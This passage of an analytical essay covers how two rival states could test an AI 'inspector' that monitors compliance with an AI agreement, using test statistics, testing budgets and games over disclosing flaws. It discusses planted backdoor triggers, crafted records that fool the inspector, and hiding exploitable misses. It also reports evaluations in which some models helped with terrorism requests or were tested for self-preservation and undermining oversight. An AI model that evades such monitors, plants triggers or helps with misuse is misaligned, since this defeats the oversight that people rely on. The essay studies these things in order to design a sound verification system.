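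Baker and colleagues assume that a government might get chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to collude, which rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance. Several computer security experts they interviewed pointed out that this differs from the threats they normally plan for.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China has an obvious reason to distrust their chips. If the machine were in China, the United States would worry about people with physical access to it. Scher and Thiergart think that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and that an attacker might extract a chip's private key unless engineers harden the chip substantially. With the key, China could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave.

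An acceptance test is easier to protect than years of inspections, because it is short and can take place anywhere. A and B could put the machine in a room that both guard, disconnect it from every network and destroy it afterwards. They would then rely much less on the chip's signature, since a chip with a backdoor would have no obvious way to leak anything except through the agreed answers. Baker and colleagues list small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure as something that still needs to be built.

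The chip could still produce false results, for example by making a flawed inspector appear to pass. To guard against this, the sides could run the same tests on an American machine and a Chinese one and compare the results inside the room. Neither country could easily tamper with both machines, although rounding differences would cause some results to differ even without tampering.

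## How much testing, and for how long

A and B also have to agree when testing may stop. Certifiers often leave this to judgement. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company that sells a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Certifiers can use the fuzzer on medical devices, but their scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no acceptable level of remaining risk, so each researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Rivals can't work this way, because their researchers may have orders about when to stop.

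How much testing is needed, and for how long, depends on whether the testers are measuring the inspector's ordinary error rate or searching for records that would fool it. More testing helps with both, but it supports very different conclusions in each case.

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose B draws n violating records at random and the inspector catches every one. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. B can reject any miss rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate it can't reject is the solution of

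(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the inspector misses nothing in n tests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This method sets the limit below the true miss rate at most one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here. So 3,000 clean tests support a miss rate below 0.1%, and a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If the inspector misses one record, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same 0.1% takes about 4,700 tests.

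*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to attempts to draw harmful answers out of AI models. For a harm that appears in 1% of answers, 299 clean prompts are enough. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that today's benchmarks are big enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

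A and B care about each rule separately, so each rule needs its own tests. If each of seven limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 35%. To be 95% confident in all seven at once, B needs about 5,000 clean tests per rule, or 35,000 altogether.

A's test for false alarms is larger but easier to arrange, because A can run its own copy of the inspector on real records it already has. To be confident that the inspector raises fewer than one false alarm per ten million ordinary records, A needs to test about 30 million innocent records without a single alarm. At ten seconds a record, 100 machines would finish in five weeks.

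B has no comparable collection of A's future violations to draw from, so it has to write fake ones, and its limit then covers only records like those. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for testing on a different mix of cases from the one the system will meet. But the tester has to know how the two mixes differ, and B doesn't know what A's violations would look like.

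Showing that a flaw exists takes far fewer tests than showing that errors are rare. If B has a phrase that hid 29 out of 29 randomly chosen violations, B can claim with 95% confidence that the phrase hides more than 90% of violations, because a phrase that hid only 90% would hide all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

### A billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far such testing could go. They were concerned with software in aircraft and trains, where requirements can be as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester had no opinion about it beforehand. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

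t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 114,000 years on one computer or 114 years on a thousand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, also recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

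A tester who already trusts the software needs less evidence, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that trust. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a tester who wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds at the start. They doubt that a developer's good record usually justifies such a belief. B has even less reason to hold it about a model that A helped to build.

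Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Fixes can also introduce new faults. Fixing the inspector is especially awkward because every retraining resets B's count of clean tests to zero.

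They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The rule of three does not protect against a rival who knows which input causes such an error, however large n is.

### Looking at the results every week

B will probably check the results every week and stop when they are good enough, but the rule of three holds only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. Suppose the inspector's true miss rate is 0.1%. A batch of 3,000 records then has a 5% chance of containing no misses. If testers may start a new batch after each miss, they will get a batch with no misses after 20 tries on average, and wrongly report that the rate is below 0.1%.

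Li and colleagues use a method that stays valid however often the testers check the results. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and, in each test, bets that the inspector will not miss. Each catch multiplies the money by 1.001, and each miss multiplies it by 0.001. If the miss rate is exactly 0.1%, the game is fair, and if the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. In both cases, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty. B can therefore reject a miss rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence as soon as the money reaches £20.

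A gambler who stakes nearly all the money each time needs 3,000 catches in a row to reach £20, as in the rule of three, but a single miss loses almost everything. Staking half the money each time limits the loss from a miss, but the gambler then needs about 6,000 catches, plus about 1,400 more for every miss. Li and colleagues spread the money over many stakes and starting dates, so testers don't have to guess the best ones.

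### When a search dries up

A search for flaws needs a different measure, because the testers are trying to cause failures and will probably succeed. B wants to know whether it will learn anything new from the next failure.

Suppose B's testers make 40,000 attempts to get a violation past the inspector and 200 succeed. They sort the 200 finds into kinds, such as splitting a run in two or claiming that inspectors had already cleared it. Thirty of the finds turn out to be the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be a new kind is

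finds seen only once / all finds = 30/200 = 15%

Of the 200 finds, 30 were the only one of their kind. Any of those 30 would have been new to the testers if it had come last, and none of the others would have been, so the next find has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. Since only one attempt in 200 succeeds, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 0.075%, or one in 1,300.

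I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 for counting species, and Böhme brought it to software testing, along with other tools ecologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. One estimates the number of undiscovered kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If B has 15 kinds seen twice, the estimate is 30²/(2 × 15) = 30 undiscovered kinds. Böhme's formulas then predict that another 200 finds would reveal about 19 of them and reduce the chance that the next find is new to about 5.5%. B can therefore estimate how much another month of searching would reveal before paying for it.

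These estimates have held up reasonably well on ordinary software. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The fuzzer favours inputs that resemble its earlier discoveries, which breaks the assumption of random draws, but the estimates still became more accurate as testing went on.

Li and colleagues adapted Good-Turing so that testers can check the result at any time. They tried their method on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 correctly labelled sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind. When a cheap AI judge did most of the labelling, they needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. Using more sessions to reduce the number of correct labels might suit A and B for the duty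 to pause and test, because fake records are cheap and the agreed checker may need people to settle each case.

### How a rival escapes the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the testers sort their finds. If B decides that its 30 one-off finds are all variations on tricks it already knew, the estimate falls from 15% to zero without any further testing. Testers will sort more broadly or more finely depending on whether they want to finish or continue. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new only if the fixes already made would not have prevented it, a definition that would be harder to manipulate.

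The estimate also assumes that the next find will come from the same process as the earlier ones. Böhme's guarantee is about what the fuzzer would find, and B's is about what B's testers would find if they carried on as before. A doesn't have to follow that process. B's testers are so unlikely to type a planted four-word trigger that it barely affects the estimate, but A can type it every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their method can't account for a failure that is extremely unlikely but extremely harmful.

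So a low estimate is a reason for B to change its method, but not necessarily to stop testing. B might begin with people writing records by hand, move on to AI agents, and then use the model's weights to compute attacks. If the third method finds five new kinds of flaw in its first week, the earlier methods had missed them. Comparing what two independent teams find gives another estimate of how many flaws remain, but A and B would have to share at least some of their findings.

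Kaur offers a way to compare how informative the methods are. Suppose a campaign of attacks would break a bad inspector 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, that is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, where a bad inspector fails one prompt in 1,000 and a good one fails one in 2,000. The 90% and 10% are invented, and B would have to find its own figures, perhaps by having colleagues plant flaws in practice copies. An attack that breaks good and bad inspectors equally often gives B no information when it fails.

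### Four ways to set a budget

A and B might limit the testing in one of four ways.

| Budget | Can the rival check it? | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal queries | Yes, if the inspector runs only on a shared machine | The side that prepares its queries better at home |
| Equal computing power | Only for the shared machine | The side with better ideas |
| Equal time | Yes, with a calendar | The side with more testers and computers |
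| Unlimited private testing on a copy | There is nothing to check | The stronger side in every respect |

Giving both sides the same number of queries can lead to a quite different test from giving them the same computing power. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a tester who can write attacks with a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a better and more expensive one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Sonnet costs ten times as much, the same budget covers 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. The paper tries to forecast which option would work better from a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries. B would use its best model under a limit on queries, but under a limit on computing power it would have to choose between a better model and more queries. A side without the best model would therefore be at less of a disadvantage under a limit on computing power.

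Neither limit covers B's private testing. B can train an imitation of the inspector, practise on it for a year, and bring only its most promising attacks to the shared machine. If both sides hold the weights, the limits can't be enforced. They make most sense when the inspector stays in a supervised room, where the purpose is to restrict what each side learns about cheating. Otherwise, the length of the testing period is the only limit that both sides can observe.

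### When one side has better testers

Equal testing time gives less assurance to the side with weaker testers. Suppose party A's testers have a 3% chance of finding a certain flaw on any given day, and party B's have a 1% chance. After 90 days, the chance of having found it is 94% for A and 60% for B. B would need about 270 days to reach 94%. If A finds the flaw, keeps it secret and later uses it, equal testing time has benefited only A.

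A might object to having to wait longer if B's engineers are slow. It might also suspect that B is understating their skill to get more time. Both complaints are reasonable, and B has no good way to answer the second. B could time its testers on practice inspectors with planted flaws, but a slow result wouldn't prove much because B could have told them to work slowly.

A gains nothing from outperforming B in the acceptance test, because either side can refuse the inspector. A side that knows its testers are weaker, and has had too little time, will probably refuse. It seems better to give both sides the same testing window, long enough for the weaker side, since neither then has to prove how good its testers are. B could also hire testers from a third country. It could not safely rent an AI agent from one of A's companies, because A might then watch every test.

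### Delay and deadlines

If the testing window is generous, one side may not want it to end. If B is training a model that rule 3 would slow down, B can work faster until the inspector is adopted. It can delay adoption without arguing against the inspector by asking for one more test, which is nearly always a sensible request. A can't tell from B's estimates whether the search has stopped turning up anything new, because B does the sorting and can report whatever it likes.

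A deadline limits delay, but A and B have to decide how to treat silence once it passes. If silence counts as refusal, B can still delay without consequence. If silence counts as acceptance, B has to show a disqualifying flaw or accept the inspector, which is a lot to ask of a state on a matter of national security. A milder rule would require each side to answer yes or no on the day of the deadline. B could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly and could no longer answer "not yet."

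If the test has a fixed length, anyone who planted a flaw knows how long it has to stay hidden. If B has a 1% chance of finding it each day, the flaw survives a 90-day test about 40% of the time and a 180-day test about 16% of the time. B could also use repairs to delay adoption. Suppose it finds six disqualifying flaws in the first month and reveals them one at a time, each just before the deadline. If each repair requires a new three-month test, B delays adoption by a year and a half. A and B could cap the number of rounds at, say, three, but if an honest tester found a serious flaw at the end of the third round, they would have to choose between a flawed inspector and none.

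The sides could start enforcing the computation threshold in rule 3, which a fixed program can check, on the day they sign. B would then gain less from dragging out the test of everything else.

Preparation can also shorten the window without weakening the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers often have to meet a deadline set by a company's release date, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it designs its tests and drafts the report of results before it receives the model. It was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model. A and B could write their fake records and build their attack tools while the inspector is still in training.

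In the same account, AISI planned for three levels of testing. Light, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard tests with some manual work would take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with full teams of expert attackers, could take several weeks. These were targets for an ideal system, not records of past tests. AISI was also testing models' capabilities for companies that wanted its help, and it thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe. An acceptance test between rivals looks for things that somebody may have hidden, so several weeks is better read as a minimum than as a norm.

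### Eleven years and one hour

Even years of testing can miss a fatal flaw. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, rested on a design that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, so specialists had more than a decade to attack it. On 5 July 2022 it advanced to the fourth round of the competition in which NIST, the American standards agency, was choosing new encryption methods. Before the end of July two Belgian-based mathematicians, Castryck and Decru, had broken it. They report in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that their program defeated the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

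The best general attack listed in Castryck and Decru's later talk took a number of steps that grew with the fourth root of p, the very large prime the scheme was built on. For the smallest version, that is about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far beyond any computer. Larger keys didn't help much against the new attack. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three stronger versions, and under five minutes for a puzzle that Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving.

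The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. The key idea was therefore older than the scheme, but nobody had connected the two. A testing budget measured in queries or computing power would not have accounted for that. An estimate based on earlier attacks could have wrongly suggested that few were left to find, because those attacks came from other ideas.

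SIKE is a single case, and other ciphers have lasted much longer, but its break was less surprising than it looks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, something that has survived 11 years has an 11/12 chance of surviving the next, so SIKE had about an 8% chance of being broken in its twelfth year. By the same formula, an inspector that has survived three months of attack has an even chance of surviving another three months and a one-in-five chance of surviving another year. This use of the formula is crude because it assumes that the tester knows nothing else about the inspector. It also assumes that the attackers don't improve, which is plainly wrong for AI attackers.

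### Testers that improve during the test

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the model had completed it in 6 of 10.

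With only ten attempts each, the newer version would come out this far ahead nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people thought the model was no better than its rival GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from the early version. If A and B use AI agents to attack the inspector, each should record which version it used.

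AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows by about 56% during a three-month acceptance test and almost sixfold in a year. Even at eight months per doubling, it nearly triples in a year.

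These figures are rough because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and many of its estimates of how long humans take were experts' guesses. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI did not measure how well agents can write a training log that an inspector will misread, which is a different skill from breaking into a network. Still, both are easier for an attacker who can try things, learn from failures and keep going for hours, so it would be surprising if agents improved at only one.

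The size of the budget matters too. AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at the network simulations. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on the shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest of these, but solved it every time without the cap. If B's agents find nothing with a small budget, B has learned little about what A's agents could do with a large one.

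B should therefore not be satisfied if A shows only that last spring's agents failed, and B should keep part of its budget for the end of the test. Rerunning the whole attack with the newest agent available might take only a few days, since the tools and fake records already exist. If the rivals are AI laboratories, each may have an internal checkpoint that is months ahead of anything the other can buy, which would make equal testing time even less fair.

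B can always say that a better tester is coming in a few months, and it will usually be right. But that doesn't justify postponing the deadline, because it will be just as true at the next one. A pass should expire, however, because the inspector stops changing once A and B fix its fingerprint, while the agents that either side could use to fool it keep getting better.

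## Whether the two sides share what they find

By the end of testing, A and B will each have a list of flaws in the inspector. If they exchange lists, they can repair those flaws and estimate how many remain unfound. But if a flaw on B's list hides violations, B could use it to cheat, and the flaw is most useful to B if A doesn't know about it.

What A does with a flaw will depend largely on whom the flaw hurts.

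| Flaw that A finds | If A reports it | If A hides it | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm on A's innocent records | Engineers can stop the false accusations | A goes on facing them | Report |
| False alarm that A can cause in B's records | A loses a way to harass B | A can use it later | Hide |
| Leak of A's secrets | Engineers can close it, but B learns where to look | It stays open | Report, with little detail |
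| Leak of B's secrets | A loses a source of intelligence | A keeps the source | Hide |
| Miss that only B could use | A closes a gap in its own protection | B may find it and cheat | Report |
| Miss that A could use | A loses a way to cheat | A keeps it, unless B finds it too | Hide, if B seems unlikely to find it |
| Trigger that B planted | A exposes sabotage, and also shows what its detectors can find | A may be able to use the trigger itself | Unclear |

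The sides would therefore report a skewed sample if left to themselves. If B reports fifteen false alarms and no misses, A shouldn't conclude that the inspector rarely misses anything. Even a side that intends to keep the rules has a reason to hide a miss it could exploit, since it may want to be able to cheat if its rival does.

### Flaws that both sides could use

The same inspector reads both sides' records, so B could also use most of the misses that A could use. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia analysed a similar choice in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010). Two states use the same software, and one finds a security hole. It can keep the hole for future attacks or tell the manufacturer, which fixes it for everyone. It doesn't know whether the other state has found the hole too. If only one state knows of the hole and keeps it secret, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. If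 either state reports it, both get 0. If neither does, both also lose δ, between 0 and 1, from the harm criminals do through the unfixed software.

In this game, it is not stable for both states to report what they find unless δ is 1. If B always reports, A risks nothing by hiding a hole it finds. Either B never finds the hole and A has it to itself, or B finds and reports it, which leaves A no worse off than if A had reported it.

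Whether both states hide depends on δ and on r, the chance that the other state finds the same hole. Suppose they are evenly matched and B hides whatever it finds. Half the time, A finds the hole first. Hiding it then brings A 1 − δ if B doesn't find it and −δ if B does, which averages 1 − r − δ. The other half of the time, B has found it first. A then finds it too with probability r, and hiding it costs A δ. Reporting would bring A back to 0 in each case, so A does better by hiding when

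(1 − r − δ) − rδ ≥ 0, or δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Both states hide their findings unless δ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.82 when r is 0.1, 0.33 when r is 0.5, and 0.05 when r is 0.9. Above the threshold, one state reports and the other keeps hiding. Moore and colleagues find that the technically weaker state is more likely to report.

Criminals have no use for a hole in the inspector, so the shared harm is instead that the agreement stops protecting either side. That makes δ large for a side that values the agreement and close to zero for a side that doesn't. Rediscovery is probably more likely than in ordinary software. Moore and colleagues cite a finding that researchers independently re-reported about 8% of Microsoft vulnerabilities before they became public, and *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that severe flaws in the Chromium and Firefox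 browsers are rediscovered more often than other flaws. A and B would spend months attacking a single model with seven rules, so they should find the same flaws far more often than people searching all of Windows. That makes reporting more attractive for misses that any competent team would find, but has little effect for obscure ones.

The sides could also reward reports, as software companies do when they pay outsiders for finding bugs. The reward might be an extra inspection of the rival for each confirmed miss. Suppose the reward is worth w, on a scale where being the only side able to cheat is worth 1. It becomes stable for both sides to report once w reaches (1 − r)(1 − δ), which is 0.3 when r = 0.4 and δ = 0.5.

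The game assumes that the manufacturer fixes a hole at once, but for A and B, reporting a flaw in the inspector can delay adoption by months. A side that badly wants the agreement may therefore hide even a flaw it doesn't intend to use.

### Rules for disclosure

A and B could agree in advance on how much each must disclose, but neither can check that the other has disclosed everything its testers know. The rules below differ in whether engineers can repair flaws, whether the sides can compare lists, and whether a side can explain a refusal.

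| Rule | Repair | Comparison | Veto | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | Yes | Yes, but whoever shows its list second can tailor it | With reasons | Test methods, sample records and ways to cheat |
| Share the kind and severity of each flaw | Barely | Roughly | With reasons that the rival cannot check | Which rules the inspector handles badly |
| Share only "accept" or "reject" | No | No | Without reasons | Almost nothing |
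| Deposit hashes of the findings, then open them together | Yes | Yes | With reasons | The same as sharing everything, once the sides open them |

Sharing everything helps the engineers most, but it also arms each side with the other's methods until the repaired version is ready, and the gain in safety is uncertain. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on when to release AI models, cites work by Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that disclosing vulnerabilities makes software much better. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) concludes from a game-theoretic model that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting scrutiny. This supports letting both sides examine the inspector, but a rival can examine it without reporting what it finds. For A and B, the value of repair depends on how many flaws there are. Repairing 29 flaws removes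 most of a cheat's options if there are 50 in total, but hardly any if there are 5,000.

If the sides share only the kind and severity of each flaw, A might learn that B has found "a serious miss on rule 3". A can't tell whether this flaw is already on its own list, its engineers don't know what to repair, and B can exaggerate.

Commercial AI testing has begun to develop rules for partial disclosure. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access to its systems as its own risk staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer evaluators with less access need Anthropic's approval to publish. Redactions can be hard to agree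 on because information a lab considers a trade secret may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

A and B could let each side black out parts of its own findings and let the other object to a joint panel. The same overlap would cause trouble, since the record that proves the inspector missed something is also the secret to be protected. And while METR knows what Anthropic has removed from the report, A would have to object to redactions in a report that only B has seen in full.

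Sharing only "accept" or "reject" protects both sides' methods, but it makes acceptance hard to interpret. B would accept if it had found nothing, and would be even more eager to accept if it had found a miss that it planned to exploit.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

By comparing lists, the two sides can estimate how many faults there are in total, including those neither has found, which neither side can do alone. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in later catches. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992. There, reviewers take the place of traps and faults the place of animals.

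Suppose A finds 20 flaws and B finds 15, of which 6 are the same. B has found 6 of A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, then B's 15 are also 30% of the total, which must be

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the sides have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so 21 remain.

With only six matches, this estimate is rough. A common correction for small samples, from the statistician Douglas Chapman, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47. Its standard error is about 10, so the true total could easily be anywhere from about 30 to nearly 70. That would still be enough to show A and B that the search isn't close to finished.

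The estimate also depends on which flaws the engineers count as the same. If they count 10 matches instead of 6, the estimated total falls to 30 and only 5 flaws seem to remain. If they count 3, the total rises to 100 and 68 seem to remain. Li and colleagues define a new failure as one that earlier fixes would not have prevented. That definition would help here, because if retraining the inspector on A's examples of a flaw also fixes B's, the two are probably the same flaw.

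### Why both lists should go in together

If B sees A's list first, it can report only the 6 flaws that A also found and hide its other 9. The estimated total then falls to 20 × 6 / 6 = 20, so no flaws seem to remain, even though B alone knows of 9 more. If B wanted to block the inspector, it could report only those 9. With no matches, the simple formula would divide by zero, and Chapman's formula would give a total of 209.

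A and B can prevent this by depositing hash commitments to their lists, so that neither can change an entry after seeing the other's:

1. On a fixed date, each side writes its findings in an agreed format. It puts its own name and a long random number in each entry and hashes each entry separately.
2. Each side gives the other its hashes. It adds blank entries up to an agreed number, say 100, so that the number of hashes doesn't show how many flaws it found.
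3. When both have all the hashes, they open their entries in turn, one at a time and in random order.
4. The agreed checker confirms that each entry really is a flaw, and the engineers then look for matches.

Without the name in each entry, B could copy A's hashes, deposit them as its own, and open them with A's text and random numbers after A revealed them. The sides open their entries in turn, which limits what one can gain by reading the other's list and then refusing to reveal its own. If B stops after A opens its first entry, B has learned only one flaw.

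B can still leave flaws out of its deposit. If it left out five of its 15 at random, the estimate would barely change, because about four of the remaining ten would match A's, and 20 × 10 / 4 is still 50. But B will choose which flaws to omit. Because the deposits are simultaneous, it has to guess what A has found, and it will sometimes guess well. Suppose it omits five odd flaws that it thinks A missed, and it is right about all five. The estimate falls to 20 × 10 / 6, or about 33. The two sides now know of 24 flaws, so about nine seem to remain, although the real number is 26 if the original estimate was correct.

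### Comparing lists without opening them

The sides might be able to compare their lists without revealing the entries that don't match. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states do this with their stockpiles of software exploits. The paper assumes that a state will be more willing to give up an exploit that another state also has, since the exploit may no longer work as intended and the other state could use it.

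Their prototype stored a hash of each exploit's description in a shared ledger. Identical descriptions had to produce identical hashes, so the prototype could not add a random number to each entry. A state could therefore secretly uncover the others' exploits by hashing likely descriptions and checking for matches. Reinhold and colleagues replaced the ledger with multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without showing them to one another. Each party attaches two random keys to every entry. The calculation returns one key if another party has the same entry and the other key if nobody does. All the parties see the returned keys, but only the owner of an entry knows what its keys mean.

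With a system like this, A and B could find their 6 shared flaws, fix them and keep the rest secret. A version that revealed only the three totals (20, 15 and 6) would let them estimate how many flaws remain without disclosing any of them. Neither side would need to trust the other's chips, which is why Reinhold and colleagues preferred this method to secure hardware.

Both versions are open to false entries. B could enter guesses to find out which flaws A knows about, or claim flaws it hasn't found so that A gives them up. A and B could limit the number of entries, but each side would also have to prove that its entries are real flaws without showing them. Matching is also harder, because the two descriptions of a flaw have to be identical. Reinhold and colleagues build their descriptions from standard catalogues of software products and types of weakness, plus the name of the faulty function.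 They would rather miss a match than report a false one, because a false match could lead a state to give up an exploit that only it had. No such catalogue exists for flaws in an AI inspector, so A and B would have to write one, perhaps using the rule, the direction of the error and the alteration that causes it. If the catalogue is too detailed, the sides will miss genuine matches and overestimate how many flaws remain.

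### Testers that think alike

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw if A has found it. This is rarely quite true, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the inspector has 20 easy flaws, each of which either side has an 80% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each of which either side has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each side finds 16 easy flaws and 4 hard ones. Both sides find about 13 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Together the sides have found 27 flaws, so they estimate that about 4 are left, but the actual number is 73.

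Studies of software inspection have found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. Adding a correction based on experience improved their results. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) found that calibrating estimates against earlier inspections has theoretical limits, which data confirmed, and A and B have no earlier inspectors to calibrate against. It recommends a formula that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Such formulas work better with more than two lists, so each side could split its testers into several teams that don't talk to each other and deposit a list for each. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the method can also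 produce extreme overestimates and underestimates.

AI testers could make the bias much worse. If both sides attack the inspector with similar agents, A might find 20 flaws and B 18, with 17 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 18 / 17, or about 21, and the two sides have already found 21 distinct flaws. The search would look complete even though they had run nearly the same search twice. Using American and Chinese agents may not prevent this, because both learn from much of the same public text and language models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

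Each side would do better to deposit separate lists for its human testers, its AI agents and its attacks computed from the weights. Comparing the list from A's humans with the list from B's agents gives a more independent estimate than comparing two lists from agents. If the estimate based on agents alone is 21 and the mixed one is 60, the sides should believe the mixed one. Neither estimate would include a planted trigger that no tester has a realistic chance of finding.

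One advantage of similar testers is that the rival is more likely to have already found the same miss, so there is less to gain from hiding it.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's AI models, using tests each had developed for its own. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies tested models that were already on sale to the public, through the interface that ordinary developers use, with some outside safety filters relaxed. Neither received the other's weights.

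The companies showed each other their results to avoid serious misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated users who asked for help with terrorist attacks or drug-making, while o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI tested whether the Claude models obeyed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed. The Claude models followed the order of priority well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

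Both companies warned against comparing their models too precisely. Bowman and colleagues had no access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning and left out o3-pro because their tools didn't support it. They also made the OpenAI models use tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI checked by hand and found that mistakes by its automatic grader had caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. A and B should expect similar mistakes in their own findings, so the agreed checker should confirm each finding before anyone counts it.

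The exercise shows that competitors can exchange and publish unflattering results, but it is little evidence of whether they would report a flaw they could exploit. Each company was looking for faults in the other's product, so publishing one might embarrass its rival without harming itself. A and B would both rely on the machine they were testing, and either could gain a great deal by keeping some of the faults it found secret.

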